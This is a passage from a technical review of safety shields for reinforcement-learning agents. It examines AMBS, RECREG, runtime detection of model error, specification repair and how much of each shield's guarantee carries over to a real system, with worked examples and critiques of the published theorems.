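where T is the extended horizon, 30 steps in the experiments, and γ is the discount factor. The discount factor works as a clock. With C = 10 and γ = 0.997, the values in the 2024 experiments, a violation at step 30 costs about 9.17, exactly the limit, while later violations cost less.

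This rule suits dangers that are nearly certain, such as the conveyor belt. The critic averages over many possible continuations, so if half of the continuations after step 15 end in a violation, its estimate is at most 5 and the program counts the whole future as safe. The shield can therefore miss random dangers beyond the simulated steps even if the critic is exact. AMBS also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because overestimates would make the shield too cautious, but underestimates are more harmful for safety.

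### Sampling error and model error

The estimated risk can be wrong because the program simulated too few futures or because the model predicts the wrong ones. Only the sampling error is easy to control. By Theorem 1 in both AMBS papers, the estimate is within ε of the true probability of staying safe, with confidence 1 − δ, if the number of futures is at least

m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.1 and 99% confidence, this gives 265 futures. The formula comes from solving Hoeffding's inequality for the number of futures, and it holds only if they are drawn from the true dynamics. The first Atari paper proved only this result and left model error to later work.

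The later theorems include the model error by assuming a bound on it. In the table, n is the horizon.

| Theorem | Statement | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2 (2023) | The estimate is within ε of the truth if m is at least (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ) | In every state, the total variation distance between the true and the learned distribution of next states is at most ε/n |
| Theorem 2 (2024) | The same, also for continuous states and actions | In every state, the KL divergence between them is at most ε²/(2n²) |
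| Theorem 3 (2023) | In a model based on counts, the total variation distance in a given state is at most α | The agent has tried every action that its policy uses there often enough |
| Theorem 4 (2023), Theorem 3 (2024) | The error in predicting the next real state is no larger than the error in predicting the next latent state | The latent state contains everything that past observations and actions reveal about the real state |

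Theorem 2 requires four times as many simulated futures as Theorem 1 because it reserves half of the permitted error for error in the model. For a permitted error of 0.1 and 99% confidence, it requires 1,060 futures. At the settings used in the experiments (a permitted error of 0.09), it requires about 1,310, but the program simulated only 512. That is enough for Theorem 1, which assumes a perfect model, but too few for Theorem 2, which covers learned models.

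The bound on the model is much harder to meet. With ε = 0.1 and a horizon of 30 steps, the 2023 theorem requires the model to be off by at most 0.33 percentage points in every state. If the true slip probability is 10%, a model that predicts 9.5% is too inaccurate. The 2024 condition implies a limit half as large, which is safer to use because 30 errors of 0.33 points can add up to the whole permitted error and leave no room for sampling error.

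Nobody can check this condition for a network trained on images. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring a single slip probability to within 0.33 percentage points takes about 166,000 trials from the same state, and an agent that sees images may never encounter the same state twice. The condition also covers states the agent has never visited. Goodall and Belardinelli write that it may hold only after the agent has sufficiently explored the whole state space.

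Both papers argue that the bound may need to hold only in the states that matter for safety. This is reasonable, but the shield is supposed to keep the agent away from many of those states, so the model receives little data about them.

The fourth theorem in the table is meant to connect the bound with Dreamer's training, which reduces the divergence between the predictor's distribution and the encoder's. But training lowers the average divergence over recorded data, whereas Theorem 2 needs a limit in every state. DreamerV3, the version used here, also stops reducing the divergence once it falls below 1 nat (the natural unit of information), while the 2024 theorem requires about 0.000006 nats in the example above. The model's real error may be much smaller than the training loss, but a low loss doesn't prove that it is. The theorem also assumes that the latent state omits nothing relevant,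 which is equally hard to test without access to the hidden state.

In a world with a small, finite set of states, the condition can be checked by counting. Theorem 3 gives the number of trials needed for each action in each state as |S|²/α² · ln(2|A||S|/δ), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. In a grid world, the number of possible next tiles can replace |S|. With four possible next tiles, four actions, 99% confidence and α = 0.33 percentage points, each action needs about 12 million trials in each state. Earlier research also gives the number of samples needed for some continuous systems, such as those with linear dynamics, but there is no comparable result for DreamerV3.

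### Five Atari games

The theorems therefore do not establish that the shield is safe in practice, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Goodall and Belardinelli trained DreamerV3 with and without AMBS on five Atari games for 10 million steps each. They also tested a Lagrangian method, which penalises violations and adjusts the penalty's weight automatically, and two algorithms without world models, IQN and Rainbow. The specifications forbid events such as crashing in the racing game Enduro or running out of oxygen in the submarine game Seaquest.

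| Game | DreamerV3 | With Lagrangian penalty | With AMBS | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 188,363 | Failed to converge |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

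Compared with plain DreamerV3, AMBS reduced total violations during training by 97% in Kung-Fu Master and 92% in Double Dunk, but by only 33% in Assault and 21% in Enduro. In Enduro, IQN and Rainbow had fewer violations than the shielded agent and slightly higher best scores. Goodall and Belardinelli could not explain this, but suggest that DreamerV3 may suit this game less well. Even with the shield, the Enduro agent averaged about one violation every 76 steps.

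The shield did not noticeably reduce the best score in any of the five games. In Seaquest, the score rose from 4,860 to 145,550, and in Assault from 14,738 to 44,467. Safe play and high scores seem to go together in these games, but they may not elsewhere. In the earlier study, which used DreamerV2 and a stricter specification, the shield cut violations in Seaquest from 15,697 to 4,889 but also lowered the best score from 11,400 to 7,040.

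Both studies trained each agent only once per game. Differences as large as those in Kung-Fu Master are unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller ones could be. The best score is also a noisy measure, because it depends on a single episode.

### Where safety and reward conflict

In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, the shortest route to a goal often leads through forbidden areas. When Goodall and Belardinelli applied AMBS there without changes, the rewards varied widely. They suspect that the two policies worked against each other. The task policy heads for the hazard, the safe policy brakes, and the task policy heads for the hazard again because it has not learned to avoid the area.

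The task policy's training therefore also depends on safety, in one of three versions. The simplest subtracts a multiple of the expected cost from the reward. The other two, PLPG and COPT, do the same but also reduce the influence of rewards that come from unsafe behaviour. PLPG scales rewards by how much an action changes the probability of staying safe, and COPT gives little weight to simulated sequences that contain a violation.

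The table compares them with a DreamerV3 agent that has a Lagrangian penalty but no shield. Each entry shows the reward per episode and the total number of violations, averaged over five runs. PointGoal2 is larger than PointGoal1 and has more obstacles.

| Task | Lagrangian, no shield | AMBS, simple penalty | AMBS, PLPG | AMBS, COPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 1 million frames | 19.2 / 24,996 | 17.3 / 9,354 | 17.8 / 13,937 | 18.2 / 10,766 |
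| PointGoal2, 1.5 million frames | 15.8 / 52,157 | 10.6 / 29,720 | 10.3 / 30,673 | 9.2 / 30,839 |
| CarGoal1, 1 million frames | 11.2 / 28,639 | 8.9 / 11,423 | 5.9 / 13,236 | 6.0 / 14,500 |

The shielded agents had 41% to 63% fewer violations, but they learned more slowly. In PointGoal1, the difference in reward was within the margin of error. In PointGoal2, the shielded agents earned at least about a third less reward, although no agent had finished learning. Goodall and Belardinelli expect the rewards to converge in longer runs. In a 10-million-frame run on PointGoal1, the two more complex versions came close to the unshielded agent's reward, but the version with the simple penalty became unstable.

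These results are more reliable than the Atari ones because the team trained each agent five times instead of once. Each run still had thousands of violations. In PointGoal1, the best shielded agent was in violation during about 1% of its training steps.

### Recovery-based shielding

After the proposed action, the simulated agent in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) follows the safe policy instead of the task policy. The shield therefore checks whether the safe policy could still recover, as the shield of Bastani and colleagues does. When the shield rejects an action, the algorithm also sets that action's value to zero in the task policy's table, so the policy learns to stop proposing it.

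The specification can cover sequences of events, with an automaton tracking progress towards a violation, as in the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. The accepted risk for a whole run, ε, is divided among the steps. At step t, the shield allows an action if the risk of ever violating the specification afterwards is below that step's share, ε_t.

According to Theorem 1 of the paper, a run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε if the shares add up to at most ε and the safe policy's own risk at the start is below ε. This guarantee seems too strong as stated. Suppose ε is 5%, split equally over two steps, and the robot starts on an ice tile where even the safest move has a 4% risk. The shield overrides the first action, but the safe policy's move still carries the 4% risk. At the second step, the shield can allow an action with a 2% risk, which brings the total to about 5.9%. The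 initial risk and the shares together stay below 2ε, and the bound would hold if the initial risk counted towards the shares.

RECREG has three modes for small, finite worlds, which differ in how the program computes the risk:

- With known probabilities, a model checker computes it exactly, and the safety guarantee applies from the first step of training.
- With unknown probabilities, the program estimates them from visit counts. The guarantee requires the estimated distribution for every state and action to be within ε′/H* of the true one in total variation distance, where ε′ is smaller than the share for the step and H* is the horizon.
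- Without a model, the program learns the risk of each action directly from experience. This has a guarantee only in the limit of unlimited data.

All three assume that any action that is too risky in the long run exceeds the risk limit within H* steps. This is plausible for a car that can no longer brake in time, but it fails for small, persistent risks. A 0.001% risk per step amounts to only 0.03% over 30 steps but makes an accident almost certain eventually. The paper treats H* as a setting that designers can increase until the agent is safe enough.

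For the mode based on counts, Theorem 2 meets the accuracy requirement if each action in each state is visited (H*/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ) times, up to a constant factor. If ε is 5% and is split equally over an episode of 100 steps, the risk allowed per step, ε′, is 0.05%. With a horizon H* of 30 steps, (H*/ε′)² is then 3.6 billion. Unlike the condition for a neural network, this one can in principle be checked, but no experiment of ordinary size meets it.

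In tests on small worlds with ten runs each, the learned modes almost always reached the required safety level, and most of the shortfalls were in larger worlds. This suggests that the required number of visits is far higher than necessary in practice, but the tests don't replace the guarantee.

For images, RECREG uses DreamerV3 with a network that predicts violations, and the model's memory has to keep track of the automaton's state. Goodall and Belardinelli write that the results for small worlds carry over if the learned dynamics are accurate enough, so the guarantee for images depends on the same unverifiable condition as AMBS's. They tested two specifications in Seaquest, with five runs each. One required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG earned more reward than AMBS and the Lagrangian method and had a low violation rate. The other specification largely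 described good play, and DreamerV3 had few violations there without any safety mechanism.

### Classifying actions without predicting the future

The adaptive shield of Bethell and colleagues uses an autoencoder to compress the current state together with the proposed action, then classifies the pair as safe or unsafe without any simulation. Prediction errors therefore cannot accumulate, and it needs no safety critic to extend the horizon. But because the shield has no model of how the environment develops, a bound on model error like those in the AMBS theorems cannot turn its classifications into a limit on the risk. Like the latent shields, it also needs examples of unsafe behaviour to learn from.

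## Detecting at run time that the model is wrong

After each step, a running shield can compare the next states its model predicted, often with probabilities, with the state that occurred. Brorholt and colleagues use these comparisons to refine the model of an unchanging environment. The methods below use them to detect that the model was wrong from the start or that the environment has changed.

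If the robot makes a move that the model rules out, that one observation proves the model wrong. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield then stops blocking anything, but a program could instead stop the agent or switch to a backup controller. A wrong probability is harder to detect, because almost any sequence of outcomes is possible under the model, even if it is unlikely.

### Five slips in sixty steps

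Suppose the model gives the robot at most a 2% chance of slipping at each step, and the robot then slips five times in 60 steps. With a 2% chance per step, the average would be 1.2 slips, and the probability of five or more would be about 0.7%, or less if the true chance of slipping is below 2%. An engineer who accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm would therefore reject the model.

The same rule, an alarm at five slips in 60 steps, misses most moderate errors. If the true slip probability is 4%, twice the model's upper limit, the alarm goes off in only about 9% of cases. At 10%, it goes off in about 73% of cases.

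Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. If the program applies the rule to consecutive blocks of 60 steps, each block has a 0.7% chance of a false alarm even when the model is right. After 100 blocks, or 6,000 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51%. The chance is even higher if the program checks the latest 60 steps after every step, because those checks include all 100 blocks and many other 60-step windows.

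One correction is to split the permitted error among the tests, as Ashok and colleagues do with their intervals. The k-th test could get 5%/(k(k + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than 5%. The test at step 60 then has a limit of 0.0014% and raises the alarm only if there have been at least nine slips in the 60 steps.

A likelihood ratio wastes less of the evidence. The program compares the model with one specific alternative, for example a slip probability of 10%. The ratio starts at 1. Every slip multiplies it by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and every normal step multiplies it by 0.90/0.98 ≈ 0.918. If the model is right, the expected value of the ratio never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, from 1939, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the robot runs. Five slips in 60 steps give

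5⁵ · 0.918⁵⁵ ≈ 29,

so this monitor would raise the alarm. If the true slip probability is 10%, the ratio reaches 20 after about 43 steps on average, which include about four slips.

This version is slow to detect a change. After 1,000 steps with the expected 20 slips, the ratio is about 10⁻²², and if a frost then raises the slip probability to 10%, the ratio takes about 650 more steps to reach 20. The usual remedy is to reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The 5% limit for the whole run then no longer holds, but false alarms are on average at least as many steps apart as the threshold value. With a threshold of 10,000, the monitor detects the frost after about 110 steps and 11 slips.

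### When the evidence is the accident

Eleven slips are acceptable if a slip only delays the robot, but on the ice tiles beside the lava the first slip is already an accident. Suppose the model gives a risk of 0.1% per step and the true risk is 2%. The robot then falls in after 50 steps on average, and every safe step before that is evidence for the wrong model. A test that counts accidents cannot raise an alarm before the first accident, and the rarer a dangerous transition is, the longer the first accident takes to occur on average.

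A monitor can give earlier warning by counting harmless events that share a cause with accidents. Small skids in the middle of a frozen yard would reveal the frost before the robot reaches the edge. This also assumes that skids and falls become more likely together. As in training, the shield limits the evidence by keeping the robot off tiles the model treats as deadly, so the monitor may never detect that one of them is safe.

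### Several candidate models at once

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes a program that starts with several candidate models, allows only actions that are safe under all of them, and discards a model as soon as an observation contradicts it. The program therefore restricts actions from the start, without waiting to detect a model error.

Each candidate consists of a control program, which picks an action such as an acceleration, and differential equations for what happens next. Before the system runs, KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for such systems, checks a proof that the control program keeps the system safe if the equations are right. The tool ModelPlex turns the proven model into two quick checks. The controller monitor checks whether the proven control program permits a given action in a given state. The model monitor checks whether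 the equations permit the next state, given the previous state and the action.

At every step, the program does the following:

1. It discards every model whose model monitor rejects the last transition.
2. It offers the agent only the actions that pass the controller monitors of all remaining models.
3. The agent chooses one of these actions and learns from the result as usual.

For example, a car moving at speed v towards an obstacle can stop in time if the distance is more than v²/(2B), where B is its braking deceleration. At 20 metres per second, ignoring reaction time, it needs 25 metres if B is 8 m/s² and 50 metres if B is 4 m/s². While both values are candidates, the car has to keep 50 metres away. Once it has braked at 8 m/s², the program discards the weaker value, and the car may approach to 25 metres. Here an observation that contradicts a candidate value loosens the shield, whereas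 an alarm from a statistical monitor is a reason to tighten it.

Fulton and Platzer prove (Theorem 1) that if one of the initial candidate models is accurate, the system never enters an unsafe state, during learning or afterwards. Observations never contradict the accurate model, so it stays in the set. Every action the agent takes has therefore passed that model's controller monitor, and the proof for that model shows that the next state is safe. The argument isn't statistical, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the number of checks.

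The theorem also requires at least one action in every state to be safe under all the remaining models. This can fail if the models differ too much, for example if braking is the only safe action under one model but unsafe under another because a truck is close behind.

The method also relies on observations that can contradict a model outright. If a sensor is slightly off, the program could discard the accurate model, so the candidate models need a noise term. If a model is wrong only about the probability of a slip, no single outcome can contradict it, and the program would never discard it.

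The theorem applies only if at least one candidate model is accurate. Otherwise, the agent may follow models that are all wrong in some way it has not yet observed. If observations eliminate every candidate, no monitor is left to reject an action, so the published algorithm allows every action. A sensible implementation would stop the system when no candidates remain.

The program also cannot return to a discarded model if the environment changes back. For tasks with several stages, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models at the end of each stage.

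Some methods generate candidate models at design time by changing a model and its proof together. The change can fill in an unknown parameter, add a disturbance to the equations or let a stationary obstacle move in a circle. Another method learns linear equations from recorded data and produces a controller and a proof for them. Proofs take too long to compute while the system is running, so if the system behaves in a way that no one prepared for, no candidate will match.

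How long it takes to find the right model depends on the agent's actions. One version of the algorithm sometimes makes the agent take an action that would produce different outcomes under different candidate models. If every wrong model has such an action in every state, and that action is safe under all the candidates, the algorithm eventually discards all the wrong models with probability one, though the proof doesn't bound how long this takes. Until then, the system is safe but more restricted than necessary.

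Fulton and Platzer tested the method in simulations that met its main condition, that the true model is among the candidates. In the first, a cruise control had to keep its distance from the car ahead while its acceleration was scaled by an unknown factor, chosen at random for each episode. Over 1,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, the agent never crashed and earned more reward than an agent using the team's previous method, which crashed 204 times. In the second, a car crossed an intersection and then had to avoid a pedestrian who might or might not step onto a crosswalk, again without violations. The experiments confirm that the method works when the condition holds, but they don't test what happens when it fails.

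*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, which Platzer co-wrote, handles uncertainty by bounding parameters within one fixed proof rather than by listing separate models.

### Inferring friction and gravity

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot for which mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity vary between episodes. The robot cannot measure these values, but it can infer their effects from its own movements.

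Their predictor is a function encoder, a small set of neural networks g₁ to g_k whose outputs the program adds up with adjustable weights:

predicted next state = b₁ · g₁(s, a) + … + b_k · g_k(s, a).

The team trains the networks in advance on 1,000 episodes with varied physics and then keeps them fixed. During an episode, the program only recalculates the weights b so that the networks' weighted sum fits the recent transitions. With three networks, as in the main experiments, this is a quick least-squares calculation. The networks need not correspond to friction or mass, but the weights together describe how the robot currently behaves. The policy also receives the weights as input. On test data with unfamiliar physics, the function encoder predicted the next state about as accurately as networks that received the true parameters.

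The shield acts only when the robot is close to an obstacle. It samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each one leads, and scores it by the predicted distance to the obstacle minus a margin. The margin is twice the current error bound, because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle can both be wrong. The shield picks at random among the best actions with positive scores. If no score is positive, it takes the action with the highest score, which may still be unsafe.

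### Conformal prediction

The error bound comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit for the next one. The method needs no assumptions about the predictor or the distribution of the errors. Suppose the program has recorded 99 prediction errors and needs a limit that the next one exceeds at most 2% of the time. It sorts the errors and takes the 98th smallest. If all 100 errors, including the next one, are equally likely to come in any order, the next one is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the limit only if it ranks 99th or 100th, which has a probability of 2%. In general, with t past errors and a permitted failure rate δ, the limit is the error at rank (t + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

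A poor model therefore produces a wide margin and a cautious shield. But the guarantee depends on the errors being exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A moving robot violates this condition because it keeps entering new situations. After a sudden change from dry floor to ice, for example, past errors are a poor guide to new ones.

Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version, which raises the limit after the error exceeds it and lowers it slowly while the error stays within it. This keeps the long-run share of failures close to δ without assuming exchangeability. It does not bound the failures over any particular period, so they may cluster just after a change or close to obstacles, where they do the most harm.

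According to Kwon and colleagues' theorem, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + q(1 − δ),

where q is the share of steps at which no action passes the check. With their δ of 2% and a q of zero, a 1,000-step episode may include 20 unsafe steps. With a q of 10%, the limit is 11.8%. The theorem assumes that the error bound holds with probability 1 − δ and that sampling finds a safe action if one exists, and nobody knows q in advance.

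### No alarm, and a hundred steps of warm-up

This shield updates its weights continuously from the data instead of detecting at a particular moment that the model is wrong. Unfamiliar physics produces larger errors, which widen the conformal margin. At the start of each episode, the program has no errors from which to compute the margin, so it collects them for the first 100 steps without applying one, which leaves the robot least protected when it has the least data about its own dynamics.

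Kwon and colleagues trained two simulated robots on four tasks, with each physical parameter between 0.3 and 1.7 times its normal value. They then tested the robots with values between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5 times normal, and added two hazards in three of the tasks. They show the violations under these shifted conditions only in plots. In the plots, the full method combined a high reward with a low violation rate in all four tasks, while two of the six comparison algorithms were similarly safe but earned much less reward. They repeated each training run only three times.

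For the training range, the table shows the percentage of steps with a violation near the end of training, for two standard algorithms with and without the full method. The method consists of the shield, here with ten sampled actions, and an extra training term that discourages risky actions. The unshielded algorithms received the true physical parameters, while the shielded versions had to infer them.

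| Task | RCPO | RCPO with the method | PPO-Lag | PPO-Lag with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach a goal | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.35 | 2.86 |
| Point robot, press a button | 1.69 | 1.98 | 2.94 | 2.87 |
| Point robot, push an object | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Point robot, drive in a circle | 2.47 | 2.16 | 13.38 | 2.42 |
| Car, reach a goal | 2.23 | 1.84 | 3.36 | 3.79 |
| Car, press a button | 1.89 | 1.92 | 3.58 | 3.35 |
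| Car, push an object | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Car, drive in a circle | 1.58 | 1.44 | 2.57 | 1.01 |

With RCPO, violations fell in four tasks and rose in the other four, mostly by less than the variation between runs. With PPO-Lag, they fell in seven tasks, but the drop was large only in the two circle tasks. Matching an algorithm that receives the true parameters is an achievement, but most of the violation rates remain around 1% to 4% of steps, which is high for a safety mechanism.

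Sampling more actions did not reliably help. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to large prediction errors, which make the safety scores unreliable. They also warn that the guarantee could give false confidence if the data collected in advance cover extreme physics poorly. The shield checked 7% to 29% of steps, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer.

### Repairing a broken assumption

The function encoder can adjust quantities such as friction, but it cannot represent a new rule. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* repairs the rules, which are a list of assumptions about the environment and guarantees for the system.

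The main example is a pump in a mine. After high water, the pump must be on, and after methane, it must be off because running it could cause an explosion. Both guarantees can be met only under the listed assumption that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both guarantees.

A checker compares every step with the assumptions. The first step with both high water and methane triggers a repair, so detection takes one observation, as it does for Fulton and Platzer. The program then pauses the agent and proceeds as follows:

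1. A learning program for logical rules weakens the assumptions just enough to permit what happened. Here it drops the assumption that the two events never coincide.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still meet all its guarantees.
3. If it cannot, the tool produces a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees, repeatedly if necessary, until the system can meet them.
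4. The tool computes a new shield from the repaired list.

In the mine, the repaired guarantee requires the pump to run after high water only if there is no methane. Weakening the methane rule would also have removed the contradiction, but the team kept that rule because an explosion is the greater danger.

By the repair theorem, the new assumptions allow everything the old ones did as well as the observed violation, and the system can meet the new guarantees under them. The agent can therefore always continue from its current state. It may still be unsafe by the original standard, because the repair may have weakened the guarantees and the new assumptions may also turn out to be wrong.

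Repair time matters because the water keeps rising while the agent waits. The team gives no repair times and says the repair loop could be a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. The theorem does not cover what happens during the pause.

There are also assumptions the checker cannot disprove. The guarantee that high water always eventually recedes depends on the assumption that methane will again and again clear for at least two consecutive steps. This is a liveness assumption, a claim that something will eventually happen. No finite record can disprove such a claim, so the checker can only warn that the clear period is overdue.

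### Results in the mine and in Seaquest

The team trained agents in a mine where the assumption held and tested them in one where high water and methane could coincide. Agents with the adaptive shield met the repaired guarantees in every test episode, while those with unrepaired shields failed in every episode. The average reward was −765 with the adaptive shield and −1,018 with a fixed controller built in advance from the repaired list. Unlike the fixed controller, the learning agent could, for example, pump while electricity was cheap.

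The second test used the submarine game Seaquest. The shield assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but consumption doubled once the level fell to 48 of 64 units. The adaptive shield again prevented every violation in the tests, over five training runs. To do so, the repair removed the goal of always reaching divers in the two deepest zones. The average reward was 225 in training and 59 after the change. Two algorithms that use penalties instead of a shield also never ran out of oxygen, but they earned only about 20.

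This success is limited because the full specification already had a variable for faster consumption and a rule that the level then falls by two units per step. The original list contained the assumption that the faster rate never starts. The repair deleted that assumption for the one oxygen level at which the change had occurred, so the program did not have to work out how fast the oxygen was falling. If the designers had not thought of a second rate, the program would have had to formulate the new rule itself, which is harder.

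The timing of the change was also favourable. The submarine can dive to a depth of 92 and rises by 4 per step, so it needs at most 23 steps to surface, which use 46 units of oxygen at the doubled rate. The checker detected the change with 48 units left, so the submarine could still surface from any depth with at least one step to spare. If consumption had doubled at 30 units, a submarine at the bottom would have run out of oxygen before surfacing. The original shield would have allowed it to be there, because the ascent takes only 23 units at the normal rate. The checker would have detected the change just as quickly, but the repair would have had to weaken the oxygen guarantee.

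## How much of the guarantee reaches the real system

Every theorem about a shield applies either to a model or to a real system that has a stated relation to the model. To rely on the theorem in practice, an engineer needs an argument that this relation holds. The relation may be containment, where the model includes everything the real system can do; probable containment, where it does so with a stated confidence; or closeness, where the model's probabilities are close to the real ones. The engineer can also test the shielded system directly, without relying on the model. An argument from the model to the real system can't establish more than the shield guarantees in the model, and many shields guarantee little even there.

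### The guarantee inside the model

A shield that limits only the risk of each action, such as the one by Brorholt and colleagues, gives no guarantee for a whole run, even in the model, because it does not account for the risk the agent has already taken.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that no shield can always keep the risk of an accident during a run within a set limit and also leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a coin flip sends a robot into the left or the right room. Each room has a safe exit and a shortcut that always ends in an accident, and the accepted risk is 50%. A robot that takes the shortcut in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but one that takes it in both always has an accident. When a robot in the left room heads for the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the right room, so it has to either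 interfere with a policy that may be safe or risk allowing an unsafe one.

The shield can make an assumption about the branch that did not happen. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst there, and in the paper's experiments it permitted the same actions as a shield that tolerates no risk. An optimistic shield, which assumes the safest behaviour there, blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weaker.

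Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the dilemma by having the agent choose, along with its action, how to divide its violation budget between the rooms before the coin lands. It can assign 100% to either room and 0% to the other, which averages 50%, but it cannot assign 100% to both. Because the agent commits to this division in advance, the shield can admit every safe policy.

### Containment

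A shield that keeps every sequence of events in the model safe also keeps the real system safe, provided that every sequence that can happen in the real system can also happen in the model with the same outcome. The argument uses no probabilities, so the guarantee does not weaken over time.

The model may also include behaviour that never occurs in the real system, which makes the shield stricter but not less safe. For their water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues assume an inflow of up to 2 litres per second, and their shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Assuming up to 3 litres per second would lower that limit to 90 and waste a little capacity. Assuming at most 1 litre per second would make the shield unsafe, because it would allow the valve to open at 96 litres. At the real rate of 2 litres per second, six more litres would flow in over the next three seconds and fill the tank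 before the valve could close.

Alshiekh and colleagues' game, Waga and colleagues' learned automaton, the grid shields for hybrid systems, and Fulton and Platzer's candidate models all rely on containment.

When containment fails, the theorem gives no guarantee, even if the real system makes the missing transition only once in a million steps. The actual increase in risk may be tiny, but the proof provides no way to measure it.

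Containment also preserves part of the guarantee when a shield's probabilities are wrong. If the transition graph is correct and the agent can avoid danger with certainty after some action in the model, it can do so in the real system too. On the slippery floor, the dry row has zero risk whatever the slip probability is. The estimated probabilities matter only for actions that involve some risk.

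### Probable containment

The sets learned for an interval shield contain the true probabilities only with confidence 1 − δ. When they do, the real environment is one the adversary can choose, so the real risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk that the shield computes. With an optimistic shield, however, the real risk can exceed the best-case estimate even when every interval is correct.

The confidence level and the risk limit p add up. An accident can happen because the intervals missed the true probabilities, or in spite of correct intervals, so over both the random data and the random run its probability is at most

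δ + p.

In the strictest environment of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, p is 1% and the confidence parameter δ is 5%, so δ accounts for most of the 6% total.

Lowering δ loosens the bounds only slightly. With 1,000 transitions and 100 trials of each, reducing δ from 5% to 1% raises the upper bound on the probability of an outcome that never occurred from about 10.1% to about 11.5%. A designer who wants a strict limit on accidents therefore has good reason to set δ well below p.

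### Closeness and the hη bound

A neural network that predicts the next state does not come with a set guaranteed to contain the real distribution, so Goodall and Belardinelli assume that its predictions are close to that distribution. If the total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next state, given the action the policy takes, is at most η in every state, then the probability of any event within h steps differs between the real system and the model by at most hη.

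The proof runs the real system and the model side by side:

1. Two distributions at total variation distance d share a fraction 1 − d of their probability. It is therefore possible to draw one outcome from each so that the two outcomes are equal with probability 1 − d.
2. The real system and the model start in the same state and follow the same policy with the same random choices. While they are in the same state, they take the same action, and the next draw separates them with probability at most η.
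3. They are therefore still together after h steps with probability at least (1 − η)^h.
4. If they have stayed together, the event has happened in both or in neither. The two probabilities differ by at most 1 − (1 − η)^h, which is never more than hη.

For example, suppose that every step on the real floor has a 1% chance of a slide into the lava, which ends the run, and that the model omits this transition but is otherwise correct. The total variation distance is then 0.01.

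| Steps | Bound hη | True risk | Risk according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% | 0% |
| 50 | 50% | 39.5% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% | 0% |
| 300 | Above 100% | 95.1% | 0% |

At ten steps, the bound is almost exact. At 100 steps, it rules out no level of risk, while the agent's chance of an accident is 63% in the real system and zero in the shield's model. The tighter expression 1 − (1 − η)^h equals the true risk in every row, so no better bound is possible from η and h alone.

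A shield that allows a 5% risk over h steps in the model therefore allows a risk of up to 5% + hη in the real system. To keep the extra risk to one percentage point over 100 steps, η has to be at most 0.01%. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a missed transition with that probability takes about 30,000 trials of each action in each state, none of which produce the transition.

The bound improves if the engineer knows where the model is accurate. Each step adds only the model's error in the agent's current state, so the total is the expected sum of these errors along a run. If the model is off by one percentage point on ice and exact elsewhere, and the agent spends two of a run's 100 steps on ice, the risk differs by at most two points, compared with 100 if the bound assumed a one-point error at every step. This supports Goodall and Belardinelli's suggestion that the model may need to be accurate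 only in the states that matter for safety. But for a network trained on images, nobody knows how large the error is in each state.

Their own proof reaches the same bound differently, but one step fails in general. They bound the difference in risk by the distance between the state distributions averaged over the whole horizon. In the ten-step example, the risks differ by 9.6 percentage points but the averaged distributions differ by only 5.3, because an agent that ends up in the lava spent the earlier part of its run outside it. Their conclusion still holds because the side-by-side argument does not need this step.

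Their 2024 theorem measures closeness by the KL divergence instead, which is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that can happen. A model that lacks the slide into the lava therefore violates the theorem's condition, however rare the slide is. The total variation distance for the same error is 1%. Where the KL condition holds, Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the divergence.

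The interval shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a similar sum, Tη, but only to bound the lost reward. A large model error makes their shields more restrictive, whereas it can make a shield based on a latent world model unsafe.

### Testing the finished system

Brorholt and colleagues apply statistical model checking to their grid shields in a simulator. Engineers can also apply it without a model by running the real system. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a fixed policy's risk to within one percentage point at 99% confidence then takes about 26,500 runs. The result holds only for the tested policy and conditions, whereas containment covers every policy that obeys the shield, including those not yet trained.

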